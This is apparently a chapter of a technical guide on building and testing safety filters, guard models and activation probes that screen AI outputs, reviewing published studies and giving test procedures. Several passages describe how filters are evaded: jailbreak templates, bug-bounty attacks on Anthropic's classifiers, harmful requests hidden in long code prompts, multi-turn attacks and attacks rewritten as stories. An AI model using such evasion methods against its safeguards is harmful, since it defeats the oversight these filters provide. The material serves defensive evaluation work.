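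The reproduction also shows that the choice of threshold can greatly affect a filter's results. TweetHate's F1 barely changed over a wide range of thresholds, but the F1 of HSBERT, another filter trained on tweets, dropped sharply outside a narrow range. A threshold that maximizes overall F1 can also work very badly for one topic. With thresholds chosen this way, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, many of them friendly. This problem did not appear in the original study's results, so Becker and colleagues attribute it to their thresholds.

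When Becker and colleagues generated new texts, GPT-4 no longer produced any hate speech, even with the jailbreaks. Neither did two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b, so it is impossible to measure how often filters miss hate speech from these models. Becker and colleagues write that filters do significantly worse on GPT-5 than on GPT-3.5, but a low score on GPT-5 can only reflect false alarms, because it produced no hateful texts. GPT-5-mini labelled the new texts and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of 900. OpenAI's newest moderation model scored best on these texts, perhaps because OpenAI also made GPT-5-mini.

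### Image filters trained on photographs

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison for images. It contains 10,146 images labelled safe or unsafe. About half are photographs and other pictures from the web, and the rest are generated images from an online gallery, mostly made with Stable Diffusion. The labels cover 11 categories, from sexual content to spam. The labellers agreed only moderately, so some apparent errors may be disagreements about the policy.

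For sexual images, F1 was as follows:

| Filter | Trained on | Real-world images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | not stated | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | real-world images | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | real-world images | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | generated images | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V, prompted | general data | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| InstructBLIP, prompted | general data | 0.796 | 0.757 |
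| LLaVA, prompted | general data | 0.674 | 0.866 |

The two filters known to have learned from real-world images did worse on generated images, and the one that learned from generated images did better on them. Stable Diffusion's own filter lost 11 points on images that came mostly from Stable Diffusion, so a filter that ships with a generator needs testing like any other. Part of that loss could be a selection effect, because if some users had the filter switched on, the unsafe images it catches most easily would never have reached the gallery.

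Training data can't be the whole explanation, because LLaVA, a general model that reads images, gained 19 points on generated images without training for the task. Results in other categories are just as mixed. Q16, another filter trained on real-world images, fell from 0.641 to 0.336 on hateful images and from 0.693 to 0.612 on violent ones, but rose from 0.630 to 0.836 on shocking images and from 0.271 to 0.597 on political ones. The two halves of the dataset also differ in subject matter, and 44% of the generated images were unsafe compared with 36% of the others, a difference that by itself affects F1.

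Qu and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test of two features they had noticed in generated images that filters misclassified: an artistic style, and a grid of several small pictures in one image. They took 40 realistic unsafe images that the filters had classified correctly and used Stable Diffusion to turn each into an oil painting at six strengths. They also remade each one as a 2×2, 3×3 and 4×4 grid. After they removed cases in which the content had changed, 17 originals and 153 variations remained. The share that NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16 classified correctly generally fell as the style became stronger and the grid finer.

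The sample is small, but the design is good because each image's subject stayed the same and only its presentation changed. The errors are therefore misses caused by style. Any builder can run a similar test on a candidate filter with a few dozen examples.

Qu and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaVA on their own mix of real-world and generated images. On a separate set of generated images, the fine-tuned model had an F1 of 0.675, compared with 0.577 for GPT-4V. Across five outside datasets, the two models were nearly equal, at 0.836 and 0.830. As expected, training on generated images helped the model classify generated images, though 0.675 is still a weak score.

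### Guard models and unfamiliar policies

Most ready-made text filters are now guard models, which take a list of forbidden categories as input along with the text to be judged. A builder can replace the list with a different policy, but the model may have learned its training policy so thoroughly that the new one has little effect.

Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* by comparing guard models with the general models they were built from. One test set used a common safety policy of the kind guard models train on. The other covered risks in financial services, such as disclosing confidential information. All the examples were user prompts.

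| Guard model / its general model | Recall, familiar policy | F1, familiar policy | Recall, financial policy | F1, financial policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B / Llama-3.1-8B | 66% / 90% | 0.77 / 0.83 | 55% / 83% | 0.65 / 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma-2B / Gemma-2-2B | 82% / 92% | 0.84 / 0.82 | 48% / 72% | 0.65 / 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma-9B / Gemma-2-9B | 81% / 90% | 0.84 / 0.84 | 63% / 79% | 0.70 / 0.80 |
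| Granite-Guardian-8B / Granite-8B | 90% / 82% | 0.85 / 0.83 | 74% / 80% | 0.83 / 0.86 |

On the financial policy, all four guard models missed more violations than the general models they came from. Three of them also missed more on the familiar policy, but with higher precision, which means they flagged less content overall. A lower flagging threshold might remove that part of the difference. But the guard models' F1 scores were roughly level with the general models' under the familiar policy, except for Llama Guard's, and all four were lower under the financial policy. Overfitting to the training policy would produce this pattern.

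Misses were concentrated in categories far from the usual safety policies. Liu and colleagues broke down seven models' results by category on a third test set, which mixed familiar and new categories. On average, these models missed 3% of requests about illegal activity and 75% of those in the misleading information category. A guard model's overall recall is therefore of little use to a builder whose policy has an unusual clause.

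Liu and colleagues address this by varying the policy during training. For some examples, they delete up to five categories from the list. For others, they have a language model rewrite the policy so that a previously acceptable prompt breaks it, and they change the label to match. The same prompt can then be acceptable under one policy and forbidden under another, so the guard model has to use the policy to classify the prompt correctly.

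Rewriting policies and deleting categories in the training data raised a one-billion-parameter Llama model's F1 on the financial policy from 0.71 after ordinary fine-tuning to 0.83, and its recall from 55% to 78%. Repeating the ordinary training examples to get the same amount of data didn't help (F1 was 0.67). Rewriting policies without deleting categories produced a model that flagged everything, presumably because every rewrite turned an acceptable example into a forbidden one.

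The results for a second model, Gemma-2-2B, were less impressive. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its F1 on the financial policy from 0.81 to 0.75, while F1 with the remedy was 0.80. On the mixed test set, recall was 74% before any fine-tuning, 64% after ordinary fine-tuning and 57% with the remedy. For unfamiliar policies, the builder would have done better not to fine-tune this model.

A larger test points to the same weakness. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined nine safety datasets into GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 prompts and conversations relabelled under a single policy with 15 categories. People decided the labels only for the 12,327 cases on which three language models disagreed, although the paper describes the benchmark as human-annotated. Where the three models agreed, their answer became the label, so any mistake they shared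 remains in the benchmark.

Without further training, nine guard models had F1 scores between 0.25 and 0.80 on the GuardZoo benchmark. Mo and colleagues fine-tuned eight of them on part of the benchmark, which raised their scores to about 0.90 or 0.91. They then tested four of the fine-tuned models on two sources kept out of training, ToxicChat and OpenAI's 2022 moderation data. Llama-Guard-3-8B and ShieldGemma-9B dropped to 0.66, and Qwen3Guard-8B dropped to 0.37.

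F1 probably fell partly because failures were scarcer in the new data, three-quarters of which came from ToxicChat, but that can't explain the 29-point gap between models tested on the same examples. On data from their training sources, these models scored within a point of each other, with Qwen3Guard slightly ahead. A benchmark that resembles the training data is therefore a poor way to choose between guard models.

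Mo and colleagues' own system sends each conversation to one or more of five small guard models, each specialized in a group of risks. It was better at naming the type of violation in the new data, but no better than the fine-tuned Llama Guard at deciding whether a conversation was unsafe at all (both scored 0.66), which is the decision an output filter has to make.

Some developers train a guard model to apply whatever policy it is given. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reasons step by step about a written policy before it gives a label. OpenAI reports an F1 on ToxicChat of 0.793 for the larger version and 0.799 for the smaller one, both with a short handwritten policy. Both scores are higher than the 0.72 that Lin and colleagues got in 2023 from a small model trained on ToxicChat itself. The comparison is rough, because ToxicChat has been public since 2023 and newer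 models may have been trained on it.

OpenAI also gave its models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the label was right under every one. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard managed this 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general model it came from and 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5. This measure is strict, since a model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten unrelated policies would score only 48%. OpenAI doesn't say whether the policies were new to the models. Still, the result fits with that of Liu and colleagues. Specialized training seems to help when it teaches a model to read policies and to hurt when it teaches a single policy.

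The drawback is the computing needed to reason about every output. OpenAI runs its internal version of the model only on content that smaller classifiers have selected, and sometimes checks content after the user has received it. If the smaller classifiers miss a failure, the reasoning model never checks it, so the system's recall can't exceed theirs.

### General models against specialized filters

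Many builders have heard that a general language model with a simple prompt beats any specialized filter. Much of the evidence comes from *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), which found that general models, asked only whether a prompt was harmful or benign, did better than five specialized systems on the market. Some of the specialized systems reacted to the form of a jailbreak instead of its content, and flagged even a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it came in a jailbreak template.

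The comparison was less even than the headline result suggests. According to *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the tests date from early 2025 and covered only users' prompts. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught no direct requests in some of the most dangerous categories, but they are designed to detect jailbreaks and similar attacks, not harmful topics. The best specialized system, NVIDIA's NeMo, was itself a long prompt for a general model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Vendors may also set their filters to flag little because customers dislike false alarms, so thresholds may explain some of the gap.

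*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, June 2026), a successor to that study, reached a different result. It tested 33 systems, including current guard models and general models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best systems of both types caught 93 to 96% of harmful content in prompts and responses, with similarly low false positive rates, and the guard models typically ran about five times as fast. General models were usually better at detecting jailbreaks, although the closed ones cost ten to a hundred times as much. Two specialized detectors were best at spotting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads.

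Most builders will probably see lower figures than the 93 to 96%. For the output test, an uncensored model wrote the responses and a second model paraphrased them. The benchmark also deliberately leaves out borderline requests. A generator with safety training is more likely to fail in subtle ways, such as by including one dangerous paragraph in a mostly careful answer.

General models also differ widely in which errors they make. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general models and guard models on the same items, half of them harmful, from seven safety datasets. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Most of the general models were small, but GPT-5.4-mini still missed 19% of the harmful items. The guard models raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harmful items in areas outside their documented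 coverage.

Llama-3.1-8B is also one of the general models that did well in Liu and colleagues' study, where its precision on the financial policy was 79%. The two studies used different test items and different prompts. Liu and colleagues included the full policy in the prompt, while Hu used one generic instruction for every dataset. The prompt also affected results in Qu and colleagues' study of images. GPT-4V's F1 was 0.61 when the prompt only asked whether an image was safe, and 0.68 to 0.71 when the prompt defined the unsafe categories. A prompted general model's performance therefore depends on its prompt, so a builder should test the two together.

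The 2026 results support using a specialized filter when the policy is conventional and speed matters. When the policy has clauses that the filter's documentation doesn't mention, a better starting point is a general model with the full policy in its prompt, or a guard model trained to read policies. None of these studies measured recall on the ordinary failures of a deployed generator, so the chosen filter still needs to be tested on the generator it will screen.

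### How to try out a ready-made filter

A first trial takes a few days and mostly serves to rule filters out.

1. **Compare the policies.** List the failure kinds the builder's policy forbids and mark those that the filter's documentation covers. Check whether the filter can read the request as well as the response. Expect poor recall on anything unmarked until a test shows otherwise.

2. **Run the filter on ordinary outputs.** Take about 5,000 outputs, keep the raw scores, and estimate the false positive rate at several thresholds by counting the flags. Read a hundred of the flagged outputs. If they share a surface feature, such as swearing or the name of an identity group, the filter is reacting to that feature.

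3. **Collect failures of each kind.** Aim for about 50 per kind, from the generator itself where possible, using prompts that make failures likely. If the generator refuses, as GPT-4 did for Becker and colleagues, use a related model with less safety training or write examples in the generator's style. Keep these separate in the results, because recall on substitutes may not carry over.

4. **Compare candidates at the same false positive rate.** Include at least one general model with the full policy in its prompt. For each filter, set the threshold that gives the highest false positive rate the product can tolerate, then record recall separately for every failure kind. With 50 examples the figures are rough: if a filter catches 45 of them, its true recall could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. That is enough to tell a good filter from one that misses half.

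5. **Change the style and keep the content.** Take failures that the filter caught and rewrite them in the generator's usual tone, format and length, or redraw them in another style if they are images. Check that each one still breaks the policy. If the filter now misses many of them, its recall on the original examples was too optimistic.

6. **Decide for each failure kind.** Keep the filter for the kinds it catches well, and plan new training data or a second filter for the rest. A second filter adds its own false alarms, so measure the false positive rate again with both running.

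## Writing synthetic training data from a policy

When no existing filter covers a kind of failure, the builder can list what the policy forbids and allows, have a language model write examples of each, and train a filter on those examples together with a large pool of harmless text. Markov and colleagues used some synthetic data at OpenAI, but the best-documented case is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which stop Claude from helping people make chemical weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The "constitution" is the written list of allowed and forbidden content.

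### Listing what is forbidden and what is allowed

The policy has to be specific enough that two people would usually give an example the same label. For the version they tested for deployment, Sharma and colleagues mainly forbade help with acquiring, producing or weaponizing the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Using an outside standard meant nobody had to argue about which chemicals counted.

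The list of allowed content is longer and covers harmless chemistry, such as how batteries or soap work; everyday topics, such as gardening; and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID. These harmful requests count as allowed because this filter enforces only the chemical-weapons policy. Without such examples, it might learn to flag anything that sounds criminal.

The allowed examples also help the filter catch more attacks. When Sharma and colleagues trained with them, robustness to attacks was over 40% higher than when they used only a fixed pool of harmless text. This is because a filter that gives high scores to ordinary chemistry questions needs a high threshold to limit false alarms, which makes it miss more failures. Removing any one of the three parts made the classifiers worse, especially the classifier that reads outputs. In early trials, the team also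 reduced false alarms by adding topics that the previous version had wrongly refused to the list.

### Having a model write the examples

Most chat models write forbidden content poorly because they refuse or tone it down. According to *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), which describes IBM's software for this task, a model simply asked for "unsafe" examples follows its own safety training instead of the builder's policy. Many of its examples are harmless, and training on them leads to over-refusal. Licences also limit the choice of model, since many forbid using a model's outputs to train other models.

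Sharma and colleagues used a model without the usual safety training to write both a harmful and a harmless answer to each request. Because both answers are on the same topic, the filter can't get the label right by recognising the topic and has to learn what makes an answer harmful. Even a model without safety training sometimes refuses, so another model then removed the accidental refusals. If a refusal stayed in the data with the label "harmful", the filter would learn to flag refusals.

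Other developers generate data with many models to get a wider range of styles. For *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a guard model for AI agents, 74 open models each wrote risky examples paired with harmless ones that look similar.

Every synthetic example comes with the label the builder asked for, but the text the model wrote may not match it. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) checks the labels through a debate between models. First, a model lists the ways cases under a policy can vary and writes a borderline case with a randomly chosen label. One model then always argues for that label before a panel of judges, and the case passes only if every judge agrees with the label. Otherwise, the writing model revises the case using the judges' objections, and drops it if it still fails after a set number of attempts.

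One policy applied when a customer sent the same message several times. A generated conversation contained three questions about the payout on a bet, and its label treated them as different because one was the reverse of another. A judge objected that all three could be rewordings of one question. The writing model replaced one of them with a question about cashing out early, which made the label clearly correct.

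Mazza and Levi fine-tuned a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, on this kind of data for four policies. They tested it on examples that people had curated and on new synthetic examples whose labels a person had checked:

| Policy | Before training, human-curated test | After training, human-curated test | After training, synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated messages | 52% | 96% | 93% |
| Employee privacy | 70% | 87% | 98% |
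| Following a plan's instructions | 52% | 93% | 98% |
| Health advice | 80% | 89% | 99% |

The figures are accuracy, the share of examples that the model labelled correctly. Training improved accuracy on every policy. On health advice, the trained model clearly beat GPT-5-mini, a stronger model that only received a prompt (89% against 73%). On the other three policies, the two models were within two points of each other, and 112 to 164 test examples per policy are too few to tell which was better.

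The last two columns show that testing on synthetic data can understate a model's error rate. On privacy, the trained model made 2 errors per hundred examples on the synthetic test and 13 on the human-curated one. The synthetic cases were easier, even though the method is meant to produce borderline ones. GPT-4.1, which wasn't trained on the synthetic data, also scored higher on the synthetic privacy test (97%) than on the human-curated one (82%), so the trained model's familiarity with synthetic text doesn't explain the gap.

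### Adding variety and harmless text, then training

A model that writes thousands of examples from one prompt tends to repeat itself. To vary the examples, Sharma and colleagues translated and paraphrased them, changed the developer's instructions that precede a conversation, and applied known methods of evading safeguards. Recall at a fixed false positive rate generally rose as they added more types of variation. It also rose with more training data and a larger classifier.

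Their first prototype benefited from automated red teaming, in which a model invents new attacks, but they left this data out of the later version because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories. They advise builders to check that each attack gets a harmful answer from an unprotected model.

The pool of harmless text gives the filter examples of how people write, which invented questions about gardening can't provide. But the training set still needs the synthetic allowed examples. If every failure came from a model and every harmless text from a person, the filter could score well by detecting machine-written text, and would then flag nearly everything the generator produces.

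Sharma and colleagues got the best results by fine-tuning a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained only to predict text. Versions trained as safe assistants did worse, probably because that training had already shaped what they classify as harmful. For example, such a model may flag every discussion of explosives even though the policy covers only chemical weapons.

After training, the builder sets the filter's threshold and tests it on material from a different source. Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds partly on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They measured false refusals on 5,000 real conversations with Claude, and protection on a set of attacks, 5,681 of which used techniques absent from the training data. To test whether a filter can handle unfamiliar policies, the builder can hold back entire categories. *AdaGuard* (2026) set aside 20 categories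 before generating any policy descriptions, so nothing written for them could reach the training data.

### How well Anthropic's filters worked

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, and their best-known results come from different ones. About 183 active participants attacked the prototype, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single method that would get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions, with prizes of up to $15,000. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

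The later version was practical to deploy, but its tests used automated attacks on ten chemical-weapons questions. It blocked over 95% of the attacks, compared with 14% for Claude's safety training alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to do the same job, blocked fewer attacks, refused more real users and cost more, even with 32 examples in its prompt.

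Both systems had one classifier for requests and another for outputs, and the request classifier seems to account for most of the reduction in harmful answers. On a sample of prompts from the human attacks, the safety-trained model alone gave harmful answers about 14% of the time. Adding the request classifier reduced this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. These figures are for the prototype, which had a very high refusal rate. The output classifier's share might have looked larger if the team had added it first.

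False refusals were much more common near the forbidden topic. The filters blocked 3.4% of real chemistry-related conversations that Claude would otherwise have answered. They also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general exam set and 26% of those in a graduate-level set. Larger classifiers made fewer such errors. Chemists and other users who work closest to the forbidden topic have little effect on the overall average, so a builder should measure false refusals separately for them.

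In the 2026 follow-up, Cunningham and colleagues trained on the same kind of synthetic data but changed how the classifiers work together. Human attackers tested four designs, this time with eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

| Design | Computing cost, first design = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
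|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design clearly uses much less compute. The evidence that it is also the most secure is weaker, because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three designs that read the request and answer together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first design's rate, and that difference is harder to attribute to chance.

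Most of the fall in false refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% also came from changes other than the new design, presumably different thresholds, training data and policy. A newer build of the old design, shown in the first row of the table, had a false refusal rate of only 0.073%.

Determined attackers can still get through some of these systems. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, participants in a bug bounty found one method that defeated the first generation on many questions. Experts also broke the design in the third row, though Cunningham and colleagues report that this took substantial effort and automated tools. Attackers found no method that worked on all eight questions in the 1,736 hours they spent on the final design.

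### Why weapons instructions suit this method

Synthetic data works well here partly because a weapon recipe has to include materials and steps, whichever model writes it. The synthetic examples therefore contain the evidence that the filter must detect in Claude's outputs.

For example, Sharma and colleagues' output classifier did better on attacks built with unfamiliar techniques than on attacks of the kinds used in training. They suggest that the techniques, though new to the classifier that reads requests, did not necessarily produce unusual answers, and that some techniques made Claude's answers worse, which made them look more suspicious. The result is therefore weak evidence that the filter can handle unfamiliar outputs, but it fits the idea that an answer can keep its telltale content when the request changes completely. As described earlier, the output classifier was vulnerable when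 attackers got the model to disguise the answer too.

Anthropic also had the advantage that experts could say in advance what a dangerous answer contains, which is much harder to do for flattery or subtle bad advice. Anthropic probably wrote the examples with one of its own models, in which case they would also resemble Claude's outputs in style. A builder filtering another company's model might see a larger loss.

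Nearly all the evidence about what the filters miss comes from deliberate attacks. Nobody has published the filters' recall in ordinary use, where dangerous answers are presumably very rare. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data more representative of production traffic, more automated red teaming, and synthetic examples aimed at the boundary between allowed and forbidden content could improve the filters. They did not test these ideas.

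### How many examples a probe needs

A small dataset can be enough to train a probe. Cunningham and colleagues' probe stopped improving after about a quarter of their training data. Checkervarty systematically studied how much data probes need for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply does what the user asked.

Four language models wrote the training conversations, and the probes read the activations of Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model from Google. Checkervarty trained the probes on seven amounts of data, from 10 to 590 examples, generally with eight random samples at each size. Checkervarty then tested them on 6,462 conversations in 14 sets, each covering a different kind of conversation. The high-stakes sets contained chatbot conversations, medical notes, doctor-patient conversations, and requests to use software tools.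 Each of the six instruction-following sets contained a different kind of failure, such as refusing a harmless request or answering the previous question again.

The writing models received one of two prompts. The general prompt defined the concept and gave an example. The detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets, which a builder could write only with some knowledge of the expected traffic. Checkervarty counted a probe as levelled off once no further doubling of the data raised AUROC by more than 0.01. The table averages AUROC over the four writing models:

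| Concept | Examples before levelling off, detailed prompt | AUROC at 590, general prompt | AUROC at 590, detailed prompt | AUROC when trained on the test distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 110–170 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 110–350 | 0.89 | 0.89 | at least 0.98 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 350 to more than 590 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The last column shows that a probe can learn all three concepts, so the lower scores reflect problems with the synthetic data. The gap is largest for instruction-following with a general prompt. By the same bell-curve estimate as before, an AUROC of 0.71 means catching about 6% of failures at a 1% false positive rate, compared with about 72% for 0.98. More data from the same prompt doesn't always help. With one of the writing models, AUROC for instruction-following fell from 0.78 at 80 examples to 0.71 at 590.

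To compare how fast the probes learned, Checkervarty fitted this curve to each set of results:

AUROC(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ)

Here n is the number of examples, L the starting level, U the level the curve approaches, and k its steepness. At n = m the probe has made half its eventual gain, so m measures how much data it needs.

When the training data contained only the kind of conversation in the test set, the typical m was 7 to 11 examples for all three concepts, so instruction-following was not much harder to learn than the other two. With all the kinds mixed together, m was about 8 for high-stakes situations, 18 for harmful replies and 117 for instruction-following. These numbers differ because the kinds have more in common for some concepts than for others. Without any examples of the tested kind, the high-stakes probes still achieved 95% of their usual gain, but the instruction-following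 probes achieved only 67%. For example, training a probe to detect needless refusals does little to help it detect replies that answer an old question.

Synthetic examples can cover the right kinds of conversation and still be poor training data. Probes trained on real conversations of the tested kind were approaching an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00. With synthetic conversations of the same kind, the typical figure was between 0.84 and 0.96, depending on the concept, and more examples didn't close the gap. Better prompts could close it. For one test set, five prompts based on real samples gave AUROCs that differed by up to 0.23. If a probe's AUROC levels off too low, the builder should rewrite the prompt before paying for more examples.

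Using several writing models does not reliably help. Mixing data from all four models helped with high-stakes situations, made little difference for harmful replies, and usually did worse than the best single model for instruction-following. The best model also varied with the concept and the amount of data, so a builder has to try a few.

### A transfer test that needs no user traffic

Checkervarty's results suggest a way to estimate, before launch, whether a filter needs many examples of every failure kind or whether a few kinds will cover the rest:

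1. List the kinds of conversation in which the failure could occur, and have a model write labelled examples of each, both failures and acceptable replies.
2. Train a probe or small classifier on one kind only.
3. Measure its AUROC on each of the other kinds.
4. Repeat with every kind as the training set, and average the results.

A high average means that the kinds are largely interchangeable. On synthetic data, Checkervarty found averages of 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instruction-following. The three concepts rank in the same order by the amount of data they needed.

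The average also gives a rough budget. With K kinds and an average transfer AUROC of T, the mixed training set needs about

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a single kind does to make half of its gain. If transfer is perfect, the multiplier is 1. If it is no better than chance (T = 0.5), the multiplier is K, and every kind needs its own full set of examples. For instruction-following, with six kinds and T = 0.80, it is 3.

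The rule is only approximate and can be much too optimistic. The measured multiplier for instruction-following was about 6, twice the estimate. On synthetic data, the estimate was within a factor of two of the truth for 8 of the 13 test sets that Checkervarty could check. One reason for the optimism is that a writing model makes different kinds of conversation look more alike than they are. The same transfer test gave lower scores on real conversations, down to 0.59 for instruction-following. A low score on synthetic data is therefore a good reason to write more examples of every kind, but a high score is only mildly reassuring. The test also misses any kind of conversation that the builder forgot to list.

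All of Checkervarty's test sets were half positive and half negative examples, whereas real failures are rare. A good AUROC can hide poor recall at the very low false positive rates that a product needs. Each instruction-following set had about 100 acceptable replies, so a single false alarm is a false positive rate of about 1%. Checkervarty also used a separate set of real conversations to decide when to stop training the probes, so a builder with no traffic at all might get somewhat worse results.

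### Longer prompts and longer conversations

A filter trained on the right topics can still fail if real conversations differ from its training data in length or structure. Kramár and colleagues found this with their Gemini probes for cyberattack requests. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short: 1,928 attack requests labelled by security experts, 1,206 harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. They tested the probes on other short attacks, synthetic multi-turn attacks, and attacks placed in very long prompts full of code.

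| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, averages over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, learns which tokens to weight | 10% | 88% | 36% | 0% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 29% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe that takes the highest-scoring short window | 9% | 3% | 26% | 1.2% |
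| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 9% | 6% | 14% | 0.7% |

The first two probes worked reasonably well on short attacks but missed most attacks in long prompts. The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a few harmful sentences among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens barely change the average. The attention probe can give those sentences more weight, but apparently not enough.

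Training on long prompts fixed the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues got almost the same result from short training data by changing the probe. The new probe computes a weighted average over every stretch of 10 tokens and uses the highest average, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute a harmful passage. Averaging over a stretch also seems to reduce false alarms. One probe that relied on individual high-scoring tokens caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts, presumably because a very long prompt has so many tokens that some score high by chance.

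A probe combined with a language model made fewer errors than either one alone, though the error bars were wide. The probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination cost roughly a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt.

Neither the new probe nor long training prompts helped much in detecting multi-turn attacks. The window-based probe still missed about a quarter of them, and it missed 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to work across different conditions. The training set had only 41 multi-turn attacks, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining problem comes from the probe and how much from the data. Writing a few hundred more of these conversations would be an easy way to find out.

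## Adding labelled outputs from the generator itself

The generator's own outputs show which kinds of failure it produces, what they look like, and which harmless outputs resemble them, while synthetic data reflects what the builder expects failures to look like. In Checkervarty's study, probes trained on real conversations performed better than probes trained on synthetic conversations of the same kind.

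Acceptable outputs take almost no effort to collect. If 0.05% of outputs are failures, a builder can take 10,000 at random, label them all acceptable without reading them, and mislabel about five. Finding failures without reading millions of outputs is hard.

### OpenAI's 2022 moderation system

Markov and colleagues built a text classifier for OpenAI that covers sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. They trained it partly on production traffic. Their published rates describe user prompts (self-harm appeared in 0.04% of those sampled), so the project is better evidence about learning from live traffic in general than about learning from model outputs.

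The team struggled to find public datasets for self-harm and graphic violence, so they had GPT-3 write the first examples from templates. A self-harm template specified the narrator, the type of text, the writing level and a random word to include, such as "camera". The template also excluded the phrase "self-harm", presumably so that the classifier couldn't rely on it. The team labelled the results and used them to train both the first classifier and the human annotators.

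Public datasets worked poorly, probably in part because production texts were much longer and often contained prompts with several worked examples. The classifier also learned false clues from the public data. Because many of the hateful examples were short tweets, it learned to give high hate scores to text containing "#".

The team therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. In each round they scored a large random sample of traffic, with personal information masked, and chose texts in three ways:

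- at random, so that part of the training data kept the mix of real traffic;
- at random from texts that scored above a threshold in some category, to find likely violations;
- by picking the texts that scored closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

To measure the benefit, they trained a first classifier on 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds of selection. In each round the classifier scored 500,000 production samples and people labelled about 2,000 of them. They ran the whole procedure twice, once with this three-part selection and once with random selection only.

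| Content | Share of random samples | Share of selected samples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 |
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10 |

The 22-fold gain is a rough figure. If the percentages cover all three rounds, the random samples contained about 2 threatening texts and the selected samples about 40. One more threatening text in the random samples would have cut the ratio to about 13. But every category gained at least tenfold, and the classifier trained on selected samples improved more in every category than the one trained on random samples.

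Even with selection, only about 13 of the 2,000 texts labelled in one round were threatening. For categories that stayed scarce, the team gave a language model some real violations as examples, had it write more, and sent the new texts to be labelled. Adding these texts noticeably improved the classifier.

In another test, Markov and colleagues generated twice as many synthetic examples as they had labelled training examples, and assumed that each text matched its prompt instead of labelling it. Adding these examples made the classifier worse. Earlier studies had found that such data helps, but many of them had only a handful of real labels. Wrong labels do more damage when they are added to a large, clean dataset.

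Human labels also need checking. Auditing a random sample reveals little when nearly every text is harmless, because an annotator who marked everything as harmless would agree with the auditor almost every time. For each category, the team instead audited 10 texts that annotators had labelled as violations and 10 that the classifier scored above 50%. They also split the training data in half, trained a classifier on each half, and used it to score the other half. They audited some of the texts where score and label disagreed, and if more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, they relabelled all the texts with a disagreement.

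### Using unlabelled outputs

A builder usually has far more unlabelled outputs than labelled ones. Markov and colleagues used 100,000 unlabelled production samples for domain adversarial training, which pushes a classifier to rely on features that look alike in external and production data.

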